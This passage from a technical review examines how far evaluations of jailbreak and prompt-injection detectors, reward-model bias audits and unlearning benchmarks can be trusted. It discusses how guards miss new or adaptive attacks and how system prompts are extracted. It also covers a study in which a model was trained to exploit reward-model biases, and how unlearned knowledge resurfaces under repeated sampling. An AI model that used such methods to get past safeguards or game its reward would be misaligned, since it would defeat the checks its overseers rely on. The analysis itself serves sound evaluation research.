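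Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Many put a request in a plausible business or research setting, whereas the public example Young gives is an openly harmful request. Young also concedes that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts written in the plain style of the public ones, or public prompts rewritten in the professional style. If familiarity explained the results, the guards would do well on the rewritten public prompts and badly on the plain new ones.

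Familiarity may not explain everything, since prompts can evidently be public for years and still get past most guards. Averaged over all the guards, the error rate was between 8.9% and 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but about 55% on two other public collections of jailbreaks.

Harmless prompts also make up about 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, so a guard that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the public set. Google's ShieldGemma 9B allowed 95.9% of harmless prompts and caught 32.2% of harmful ones. Had those rates been the same in both sets, it would still have scored about 57% on the public prompts and 37% on the new ones. The different share of harmless prompts therefore accounts for about 20 points of its 27.8-point drop. For Qwen3Guard, which was good at both allowing harmless prompts and catching harmful ones, it accounts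 for only about 3 points of a 57-point drop.

IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young recommends considering it where new attacks are likely, but it was right only about half the time on both sets, so it had little accuracy to lose.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports the other large drop, from a test of Protect AI's detector on two sets of prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector's F1 was a perfect 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had generated, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues say the generated prompts may repeat publicly known attacks, and they take the results as evidence that the detector had memorised such attacks.

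A simpler explanation is that the second set tests a different task. The harmful prompts in that part of JailbreakBench are direct requests for harmful content, not planted instructions, and Protect AI warns that its detector "does not detect jailbreak attacks". In Fomin's comparison, it also caught none of the plain harmful requests, though it caught every attempt to extract a password. Because the detector was never meant to flag such requests, its score of zero on them is not evidence for or against memorisation.

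Neves and colleagues label the detector's F1 of 0.000 as the best at any threshold, but flagging all 200 prompts, half of which are harmful, would score 0.67. The 0.000 must come from one fixed threshold. The detector's AUROC on the same prompts was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing.

However, Protect AI's detector does seem to do poorly on new sources. Fomin found that it caught only 8% of injections planted in emails, documents and tool outputs, a task much closer to its purpose. Fomin had to flatten conversations into plain text for this test, which may have made them harder to classify.

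Neves and colleagues' own detector, GuardNet, fell from 0.92 to 0.714 on the same two sets. They chose the threshold for the 0.92 result by trying different values on the 50 prompts, and a standard threshold gave 0.77. They tuned the threshold on the second set too, so even 0.714 is a best case. Flagging every prompt would score only slightly lower.

### Small drops

Some defences lose little accuracy on new data. Protect AI reports an accuracy of 99.93% on its own evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used for training. The share of attacks caught hardly changed, from 99.94% to 99.74%, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from false alarms. The company tried over 20 configurations during development and does not report which data it used to choose between them. If it used the 20,000 prompts, that choice may have raised the second score.

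*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller loss for AdvGuard, a defence that protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. AdvGuard links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one and classifies the pattern these links form. Nayan and colleagues trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each family. On average, it caught 99.98% of attacks from the left-out family, with no false alarms.

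In these tests, though, all four families served to extract the system prompt and produced many related queries, which is the pattern AdvGuard looks for. A new family can have entirely new wording and still leave the same pattern. This is a good reason to design a detector around the pattern, but it also means the left-out families were not very new to AdvGuard.

Nayan and colleagues split the harmless prompts at random into training and test sets, so the test for false alarms also used prompts from the same source as the training data. They found no false alarms on these prompts.

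On attacks with other aims, AdvGuard caught 93.65% of jailbreaks and 94.31% of prompt injections, with false-alarm rates of 10.11% and 4.42%. LLM Guard, an existing filter that looks at one prompt at a time, caught exactly the same percentages. AdvGuard's analysis of links between queries may therefore have added nothing on those attacks.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

A detector can keep its AUC on new data and still perform much worse at its old threshold, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless prompts score 0 on average and attacks score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of harmless prompts and catches 91% of attacks. When every score rises by 1 on a new source, the AUC stays at 0.98, but the detector flags 26% of harmless prompts. A drop of 1 would instead reduce the share of attacks caught to 64%.

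Tehabsim and colleagues measured this with several detectors that read a model's activations or other internal signals. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts. The researchers set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a dataset of tidy written instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model. They used only 200 prompts to set the threshold, but chance alone should rarely push the rate above about 9%.

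Part of the cause was an overlap with the derivation data. Some of MTK's harmless reference prompts came from Dolly, and other Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on Dolly was too low for ordinary use.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat reduced false alarms but let more attacks through. For Llama 2, the false alarm rate on ToxicChat fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and the average share of attacks caught across 12 families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The average AUROC was 0.935 with either threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no detector that used internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

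MTK also missed almost all the attacks in some families despite ranking them above most harmless prompts. For one family on Llama 3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks. If every attack in a family outranks exactly 92% of harmless prompts, for example, the AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only the top 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the same family when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all of it when it flagged 7.6%.

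When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the reference prompts with examples resembling this family, the share caught on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. As with Akhi's 24 extra examples, a small change to the derivation data closed a particular gap, but here the average share caught across the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

The published version of MTK may also benefit from a selection effect. For each of four models, it includes a random seed that determines the reference prompts, among other things. Tehabsim and colleagues compared these seeds with about 50 others. The published seed had the highest average AUROC for three of the models and the second highest for the fourth. The probability of this happening by chance is less than one in a million, though they draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the seeds. The differences in AUROC were fairly small.

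The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for two of Fomin's datasets to 0.73 for another, so no single value suited them all. Someone who installs a detector can choose a suitable threshold only with labelled prompts from their own users, but harmless prompts are much easier to collect than examples of future attacks.

### Opponents who react

Every test described so far, apart from the tuning of thresholds, is a fixed test, meaning that its prompts do not depend on what the defence does, even if they come from a new source. A fixed test suits a truth probe, because statements about cities don't change when a probe classifies them correctly. But an attacker can see which prompts fail and try something else. In a reactive test, an opponent does this during the test, so the result depends on whether the defence has weaknesses the opponent can find, however rare they are among the prompts in a fixed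 test.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gains from repeated attempts. If a defence blocks 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 92%. An attacker who learns from each refusal should need fewer attempts. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to them, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

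Both Fomin and Tehabsim et al. limit their conclusions to prompts that do not adapt to the defence, so a defence that passes their tests could still fail against a determined attacker. The result of a test with adaptive attacks depends on the attacker's skill and effort, so a failed attack shows only that this attacker did not find a weakness.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard by placing it between a model and two automated attack tools that adjust their queries to the replies they get, including AdvGuard's refusals. The tools recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases, and a text containing it in at most 9%. Nobody had redesigned the tools to get around AdvGuard, so a more determined attacker might do better.

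## Reward model audits

When developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, the language model can learn to produce outputs that score well whether or not they are good. This is similar to an attacker rewording a prompt until it gets past a defence. Developers can find the reward model flaws that allow this by auditing the reward model before they train the language model.

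Researchers use "audit" to mean either scoring a reward model on a benchmark or searching it for biases, such as favoring long answers or bold text. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred answer and one or more rejected ones. It tests the reward model, and the data that produced the model are the preference pairs the developers trained it on, plus any benchmark results that helped them choose between versions. The data that produced a bias finding are the prompts and answers the auditor searched.

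### How benchmark prompts get into training data

A typical reward model turns a prompt x and an answer y into one number, r(x, y). Developers usually fit it to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Training raises this probability for the chosen answer in each pair. Benchmark accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest.

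The best-known overlap is between RewardBench and the first Skywork dataset. About 28,000 of the 82,000 pairs in *Skywork-Reward* came from Magpie Ultra. To make that collection, its creators gave Llama 3.1 405B only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and the model generated a request and answered it. Some of these requests matched RewardBench prompts. Nathan Lambert, who pointed out the overlap, thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of those prompts, according to Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025). If so, Llama reproduced them as apparently new training data, without anyone copying the benchmark.

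Other preference datasets have similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists overlaps between UltraFeedback and the TruthfulQA benchmark, and between WildChat and several safety evaluations. Researchers found these overlaps by searching for sequences of eight words or word pieces that occur in both datasets. Zhilin Wang points out that such searches miss paraphrases and can miss multiple-choice questions whose options are in a different order.

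The Skywork models' scores went up after the developers removed the matching prompts, so the overlap had probably not helped them much. One likely reason is that only the prompts overlapped. Llama wrote the answers in the Magpie pairs and another reward model ranked them, so the shared prompts did not expose the Skywork models to RewardBench's answers or verdicts. But the developers also retrained the models on a smaller dataset, so the higher scores don't rule out some effect from the overlap.

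Developers can also fit a benchmark through their choice of training data. The Skywork team kept the top 30% of Magpie's mathematics and coding pairs but only 10% of the rest, and lowered the quality scores of two subsets by hand, which they say "proved empirically effective". If they judged effectiveness by RewardBench scores, they used the benchmark as validation data, and deleting matching prompts from the training set would not change that.

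### Harder questions or familiar ones

Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on RewardBench, according to *RewardEval*, which presents RewardBench 2 under another name. The newer benchmark should overlap less with training data, but it was also meant to be harder.

The 20-point drop is poor evidence of overfitting because the change in format alone could explain most of it. RewardBench pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer, while most questions in the newer benchmark have three rejected answers. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would get only 73% of these four-answer questions right if its errors were independent.

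Some evidence also suggests that overfitting doesn't fully explain high scores. Skywork's second-generation flagship, trained on 40 million pairs, beat all earlier models on seven benchmarks. Most of these had been public since at least October 2024, but one of them, RewardBench 2, came out in June 2025, about a month before the Skywork report, so there was much less time for its questions to get into the training data.

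Rewording a benchmark's items separates the two explanations better, because the questions stay about equally hard. reWordBench (2025) does this with RewardBench, and its developers report that leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, in some cases falling below chance. But a model can be sensitive to wording without having seen the benchmark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that a reward model learns from a finite dataset, so even a small change of wording gives it an input it has probably never seen. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that unstable scores on altered benchmarks do not confirm contamination.

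Comparing similar models helps with this. Zhilin Wang suspected that Skywork's flagship had overfitted to JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers. In its 154 knowledge questions, the prompt tells the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". This has nothing to do with which answer is right. Zhilin Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, then rescored five Skywork models:

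| Model | Drop in points | Accuracy with repeated letters | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B v2-40M (flagship) | 13.6 | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3 8B v2 | 5.9 | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.2 | 5.8 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v0.1 | 5.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B v2 | 4.6 | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The four other models lost about 5 points each, which is a rough estimate of how much the edit lowers the score of any model of this kind. The flagship lost about 8 points more than they did, a difference of only 12 or 13 questions, so chance could explain part of it. Zhilin Wang considers contamination possible but not definite, and Skywork has not released the data that would show whether it occurred.

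Reward models can also learn quirks of their training data when that data doesn't overlap with a benchmark. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models memorise shortcuts specific to a dataset, such as which model wrote an answer, and rely too heavily on simple cues such as length when they score unseen pairs. Using such shortcuts raises a model's score on a test drawn from the same source as its training data. Researchers can look for the shortcuts directly with a bias search. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) argues more generally that fixed benchmarks cover too little to show how reward models generalise.

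### One bias search, step by step

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the whole search and tried it on an 8B Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. They measure a candidate bias, such as "triple spaces between words", with pairs of answers that should differ only in that attribute A:

R(A) = average of [r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A)]

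J(A) is the share of the same pairs in which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer with attribute A. Attribute A counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors the attribute and the judge doesn't.

The search starts from one of 20 topics, such as requests for the assistant's opinion on politicians. A language model writes prompts on the topic, and six open models answer them. Another language model reads the answers with their reward scores and proposes attributes that seem to correlate with high scores. Merging duplicates leaves about 64 candidate attributes.

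For each candidate attribute, a rewriting model edits existing answers to add it, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the edited answers with the originals. The program discards the weakest candidates, keeps about 16 with the best combinations of R and J, and uses a language model to write four variations of each. It repeats this for five rounds, testing on 16 or 32 prompts at a time.

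With so few prompts, the winners' scores are partly luck. In a later, larger test, the effect of triple spacing varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 2.4 reward points, so an average over 32 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.4. A round can have up to 80 candidates. If all 80 had no effect and their errors were independent, then by the selection formula the best would still seem to raise the reward by about 1 point, nearly as much as triple spacing really does. The actual inflation should be smaller, because many candidates are variations on one idea and because survivors from earlier rounds are retested on new prompts each round.

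Selection inflates the winners' scores on average, but an individual score can still be too low. Triple spacing, for example, raised the reward by only 0.41 in the search but by 1.27 on unseen prompts with the same rewriting model.

Wang and colleagues addressed this with two further sets of prompts. They checked the final candidates on validation prompts, correcting statistically for the number of candidates, and removed by hand any that people would not mind. This left 17 biases, from 7 of the 20 topics. On a test set not used in the search, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge.

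The seven findings that failed may still be true. The test used a stricter threshold than the validation step, and three of the seven failed only because the judge didn't clearly dislike the attribute. For example, ending an answer with "Hope this helps!" reliably raised the reward, but the judge was indifferent to it. Of the 51 estimates of the effect on the reward (17 biases, each tested with three rewriting models), 50 were positive.

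The size of the effects is less certain. To save money, Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5 mini to edit answers during the search. On the test prompts, the average effect over all 17 biases was 2.03 with GPT-5 mini as the editor, 1.31 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.80 with Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 mini gave the largest of the three estimates for 12 of the biases, compared with about six expected by chance. The search seems to have favoured attributes that score well when GPT-5 mini adds them, and testing on new prompts alone doesn't correct for that. GPT-5 mini may also edit more heavily, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

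Many of the biases may be limited to their topic. Wang and colleagues tested triple spacing on all 20 topics, and the average effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, with negative effects for seven topics. The mean over all 20 was only 0.07, so the model is biased towards triple spacing on some topics but not in general.

The search and the test used the same judge to decide what was undesirable, so testing on fresh prompts can't reveal the judge's mistakes. One confirmed "bias" was advising people to speak to a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing them distress, and not everyone would call that a flaw.

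### Finding and confirming in other systems

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in language models that act as judges. They found candidates on RewardBench by having a stronger model rewrite rejected answers and study the target model's mistakes. They then added each candidate bias to the rejected answers in JudgeBench and kept it if the target model's error rate rose at all. Across seven models, the biases they kept raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average.

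That average comes from the same JudgeBench data that decided which biases to keep, so it could hardly have been negative. Luck probably explains only a minor part of it, though. If useless rewrites randomly flipped a fifth of the verdicts on 350 pairs, about half of them would pass the filter, with an average rise of about 1.9 points. The lenient filter affects the number of biases more than the average. The model with the most "validated" biases, 48, had an error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting, close to guessing. A weak judge may really have more biases, but random changes in its verdicts would also let more candidates through the filter.

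*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates the steps more strictly, mainly for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for a particular word. Each pattern has to be associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. The language model sees examples from both parts when it proposes patterns, but not their labels, so it can't base its proposals on chance matches with the labels.

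A model may not rely on an association found in the data, so Ravuru and Srivastava edit examples to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, then measure whether the classifier's prediction changes. Nine of ten patterns passed this test for one classifier, BERT, but only six passed for another, RoBERTa, trained on the same data. They also ran the first two steps of their method on RewardBench 2 and found associations, but they skipped the editing test. Those findings are therefore about the benchmark, and some reward models may not rely on the patterns.

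He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *REWARDEXPLAINER*, test explanations of a reward model's scores in both directions. If the model supposedly scored an answer higher because it sounded confident, then adding confidence to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. They trained language models to write explanations that pass this test, but afterwards only 38 to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the models, so an explanation that sounds plausible is weak evidence of what the reward model rewards.

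*One Bias After Another* tests biases that its researchers specified in advance, so it has less of the selection problem that comes from searching hundreds of candidates. To test for length bias, they gave five reward models school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older model did no better than chance at telling the wrong answer from the correct one of similar length, but it usually scored the long correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models penalised long answers, although their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. A test that checked only for a preference for long answers would have missed this penalty.

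No published study seems to measure directly how much audit findings shrink on fresh prompts, by reporting the effects of the same selected biases on both the search prompts and fresh ones. This would take little extra work. Wang and colleagues already measure effects on the search prompts during their search and on fresh prompts in their final test, but they report both for only one bias.

### What removing a bias improves

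Finding a bias is more useful if correcting it also improves the reward model on data not used to develop the correction. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied attributes chosen in advance, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They used Skywork's preference data to learn how each attribute affects a reward model's final layer and how to weaken that effect. For a new dataset, the method uses the answers and their rewards to select which corrections to apply, and doesn't need data on which answers people preferred.

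This tests the corrections on data from a new source, and the gains were large. Over five reward models, average accuracy rose by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. But all three benchmarks focus on bias or style. On Arena-StyleConflict, the average rose from 33% to 51%, and choosing at random would have raised it to 50%. Two of the five models ended clearly above 50%, so the corrections did more than add noise to those two. Better scores on these benchmarks don't show that a reward model has become better at judging ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues chose the strength of each correction to change the rewards as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs within a fixed limit, so the method allows some loss on ordinary data.

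Removing a bias from a reward model usually has little effect on its performance on more general benchmarks. *One Bias After Another* computes a direction for a bias in the same way as a steering vector and removes it from the reward model's activations. This reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. When He and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on examples of the biases they had found, the models improved on benchmarks of reward hacking and largely kept their performance on JudgeBench. Neither result shows that removing a bias makes a reward model better at unrelated judgments.

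A correction can also create a new problem, as with the reward models that now penalise long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts training pressure towards others. The best test may therefore be to train a language model with the corrected reward model and examine what it writes. Liu and colleagues did this, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found less padding and less sycophancy at about the same quality.

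### Holding out biases instead of prompts

Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about 52 reward model biases, trained it to exploit most of them, and then tested whether it also exploited the few left out of that training. A replication on Anthropic's alignment blog used 51 biases and kept five out of the training data. For each prompt, it paired the two answers that exploited the most biases with the two that exploited the fewest, and trained the model to prefer the answers that exploited more.

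Suppose the model was trained on text describing how reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, but no training example rewarded it for adding chocolate. If it starts adding chocolate to recipes anyway, the training on other biases must have carried over to this one. Success on the held-out biases therefore shows that the model learned something more general than a list of separate habits, such as doing whatever it has been taught that reward models score highly.

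The held-out biases came from the same list as the others, and the model had read about all of them, so the test is narrower than it may seem. If we count each bias as one item, this is a same-source test with only a few items. It can't show that the model would discover and exploit a bias nobody had described to it.

The held-out biases also don't show whether an audit works, since the researchers knew what to look for. Marks and colleagues tested that separately by asking teams of auditors to work out what was wrong with the model. Not all the teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of work, according to *DIFF MINING* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). Kocher and colleagues tried an automatic method on a model with planted biases. The method compares the model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning. The words whose probability rose most pointed to about a third of the biases.

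They could calculate that share only because researchers had planted the biases and had a complete list of them. It measures how many of the known biases a method finds, but not how many of its other findings are false or exaggerated. Planted biases may also be unusually easy to find. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argue that models with narrow fine-tuning are unrealistically easy to detect, and who recommend mixing in unrelated training data to make the test harder.

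## Unlearning

In some unlearning benchmarks, researchers teach a model invented facts, apply a method that should remove them, and check whether the facts are gone. They know exactly what to look for, as do researchers who plant biases in a model before an audit. The check usually repeats the questions used in the removal, so it can miss knowledge that a different question would bring out.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

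Most unlearning methods train the model further with an altered objective. For a question q and an answer a made up of n tokens, the usual loss is

ℓ(q, a) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability. Ordinary training lowers it. A standard unlearning method called gradient difference raises it on the forget set F and holds it down on the retain set R, by minimising

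−L(F) + λ · L(R)

L is the average loss over a set, and λ is the weight on keeping the model's other knowledge. The first term has no lower limit because the model can always make an answer less likely, so too much training can ruin the model.

Other methods differ mainly in how they treat the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the answers in the forget set like the rejected answers in preference training. Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's activations on the forget text and preserves them on other text. A third approach trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

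### Invented authors

For the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They trained models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For comparison, they trained a "retain model" only on the pairs about the other authors.

The main score uses the same questions as the unlearning, but with slightly different answers. For example, one question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The scorer takes a reworded correct answer (historical fiction) and five wrong ones (such as romance). It adjusts each answer's probability for length, then divides the average for the wrong answers by the probability of the correct one. A statistical test compares the unlearned model's ratios across the forget set with those of the retain model. The resulting p-value is called the "forget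 quality", and a high value means that the test found no significant difference between the two models.

A high p-value means less when the forget set is small. A forget set of two authors has only 40 questions, so the two distributions have to differ by about 30 percentage points at some value before p falls below 0.05. With 400 questions, about 10 points are enough. The first methods still did badly. When Maini and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B forget two authors, forget quality never exceeded 0.01. On larger forget sets some methods scored well, but those models had become useless, and some wrote gibberish after two passes through the data.

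This is a suitable test of whether a model behaves as if it had never trained on those texts. The authors exist nowhere else, so a model can only have learned about them from the pairs, and the retain model is the right comparison. The test is a weak one of whether the knowledge is gone, and Maini and colleagues warn that a method may change a model's outputs only around a particular query.

### Harmless changes to the questions

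In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested several benchmarks using changes that an ordinary user might make by accident. They excluded nonsense strings, other languages and anything else a user would type only to attack the model.

A test of TOFU used prompts that joined two of the benchmark's questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model that had never seen the forgotten author got that answer wrong and the other right, as it should. A model trained to say it didn't know refused both questions. ECO, which first classifies each prompt as "forget" or "retain", answered both correctly and so revealed the forgotten author's name. Gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the forget set, did best on the paired questions, although it had looked weaker on single questions.

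The second change was to WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its developers measure retained knowledge with MMLU, a general knowledge test. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget data. The original model generally did slightly better, probably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's accuracy fell about 28 points from 57.1%, close to the level of random guessing. This shows that the method damaged harmless knowledge more than the standard test had revealed, but not that dangerous knowledge survived.

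They also found methods that fitted the test questions. In TOFU, every question or answer contains the author's full name, so a filter can look for the names of forgotten authors and refuse when it finds one. Such a filter blocked 100% of the forget questions in the two smaller settings and 99.7% in the largest, without losing any retained answers. The filter removes nothing from the model, and it wouldn't get a valid forget quality score because a fixed refusal leaves the ratio of probabilities undefined.

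ECO's developers trained its WMDP classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the articles provided for unlearning. The classifier relied on a line that the testing software puts before each question to name its topic. Many of the retain topics contain the word "college". When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

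They then built their own classifier to block WMDP questions. When they trained it on the articles, it did no better than chance on the questions, which have a very different format. When they trained it on half of the questions, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.7% on the half it hadn't seen, and to 32.8% on all of them. The change of format therefore mattered much more than reusing the training questions, which barely affected the result.

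PKU-SafeRLHF provides held-out data, but some researchers still reported results on the examples they had trained on. RWKU names a celebrity to forget and provides no original training data. The methods tested on it could not make a model forget the person without also losing closely related facts. A well-known model that had unlearned Harry Potter through sentence completion still answered multiple-choice questions about the books.

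*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which researchers kept a set of prompts out of training, the decision about when to stop, and the benchmark results.

### More questions about the same facts

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests unlearning with reversed and indirect questions as well as direct ones. It reports a forget rate, where lower means more successful forgetting. Every method had a low rate on direct questions about the Challenger disaster, but three methods, including NPO and RMU, had rates of at least 92% on the wider set of questions. Using the wider set for the unlearning too solved the problem for every method except RMU.

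A multi-hop question requires the model to combine facts, for example by asking where the author of a certain book was born without naming the author. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested three ways of recovering unlearned answers on both multi-hop and single-fact questions. For five unlearning methods, the multi-hop answers were easier to recover in most of the models. The paper concludes that these methods block the direct route to a fact but leave the connections around it in place.

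Another possible reason is that the model infers the erased fact from related facts it still knows. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can do this even when it has low confidence in the related facts, and a multi-hop question may supply some of them. Putting the same question to a model that never learned the erased fact would show how much inference alone can achieve.

The number of facts a test covers matters too. MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books, has only 100 questions for each. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) extracted facts from the texts automatically and estimated that MUSE's questions cover 0.8% of the facts in the news articles and 7.1% of those in the books. It then generated 69,609 questions about the news and 111,855 about the books.

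They report about a thousand times as many cases of surviving knowledge as MUSE does, mostly because they ask about 700 times as many questions on the news alone. Comparing the measured effect of unlearning on each test is more informative. The table shows how many news questions were answered correctly, by two automatic criteria, after a version of gradient ascent that also keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

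| Test and criterion | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, all the answer's words present | 33 | 18 | 45% |
| New questions, all the answer's words present | 4,688 | 3,702 | 21% |
| MUSE, same meaning | 19 | 3 | 84% |
| New questions, same meaning | 23,605 | 21,650 | 8% |

The method looks far less effective on the larger set, but the MUSE counts are small. A model that had never read the articles would also get some of the new questions right, so a 100% reduction was not possible.

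Wider coverage can also make a method look worse than it is. About a third of the facts in the news forget set also appeared in the retain set, so a model should still know them. With these facts included, the unlearned model in the table answered 10.5% of the questions with all the right words. After Jiang and colleagues removed them, that figure fell to 5.3%. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark designed around this kind of overlap.

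### Asking the same question 128 times

Most benchmarks examine one answer per question, built from the most probable token at each step. Deployed chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so an unlikely answer can appear if a user asks often enough. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by scoring k answers to the same question and taking the highest score:

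leak@k = average of max(S₁, …, S_k)

On TOFU, each score S is 1 if a language model judges that the reply implies the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 1B with fully random sampling.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
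| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The last row weakens that conclusion, because a model that never saw the forgotten authors still produced the right answer within 128 attempts for 62% of the questions. Much of the apparent leakage is therefore guesswork. NPO scored 0.037 above that model with one answer and 0.123 above it with 128, while gradient difference's lead grew from 0.092 to 0.213. Repeated sampling reveals surviving knowledge in these two cases, but much less than the raw scores suggest. LoUK scored below the comparison model throughout.

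The comparison would be sharper if it focused on questions the untrained model can hardly ever guess. There must be many of these, because a model with a 17% chance on every question would almost certainly guess each answer within 128 attempts, and the untrained model reached only 62%. A correct answer to one of them is much better evidence of surviving knowledge than a correct answer to an easy question.

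On the news articles in MUSE, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply rose from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO. Guessing can raise this score too. One question is which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and a model that had never trained on the article gave the right answer, 669, in one of 64 attempts.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, has by far the lowest scores on TOFU. It repeatedly samples answers to the forget questions, adds the most revealing answers to the forget set and trains against them. The benchmark then samples answers to the same questions, so this is a same-data test. RULE's score of 0.041 is far below the 0.622 of a model never trained on TOFU's authors. RULE seems to have trained the model to avoid correct answers, even ones it could otherwise have guessed. This avoidance alone could reveal which questions someone wanted the model to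 forget.

A single reply can mislead in the same way. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a TOFU question about the language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Unlearning lowered the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the reply's word overlap with that answer from 1.00 to 0.20, yet the reply still contained the correct language, "English". The scores were low because they measured the whole sentence. But "English" is an easy guess, so the reply is poor evidence that the model remembered anything.

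### Retraining on some facts and testing others

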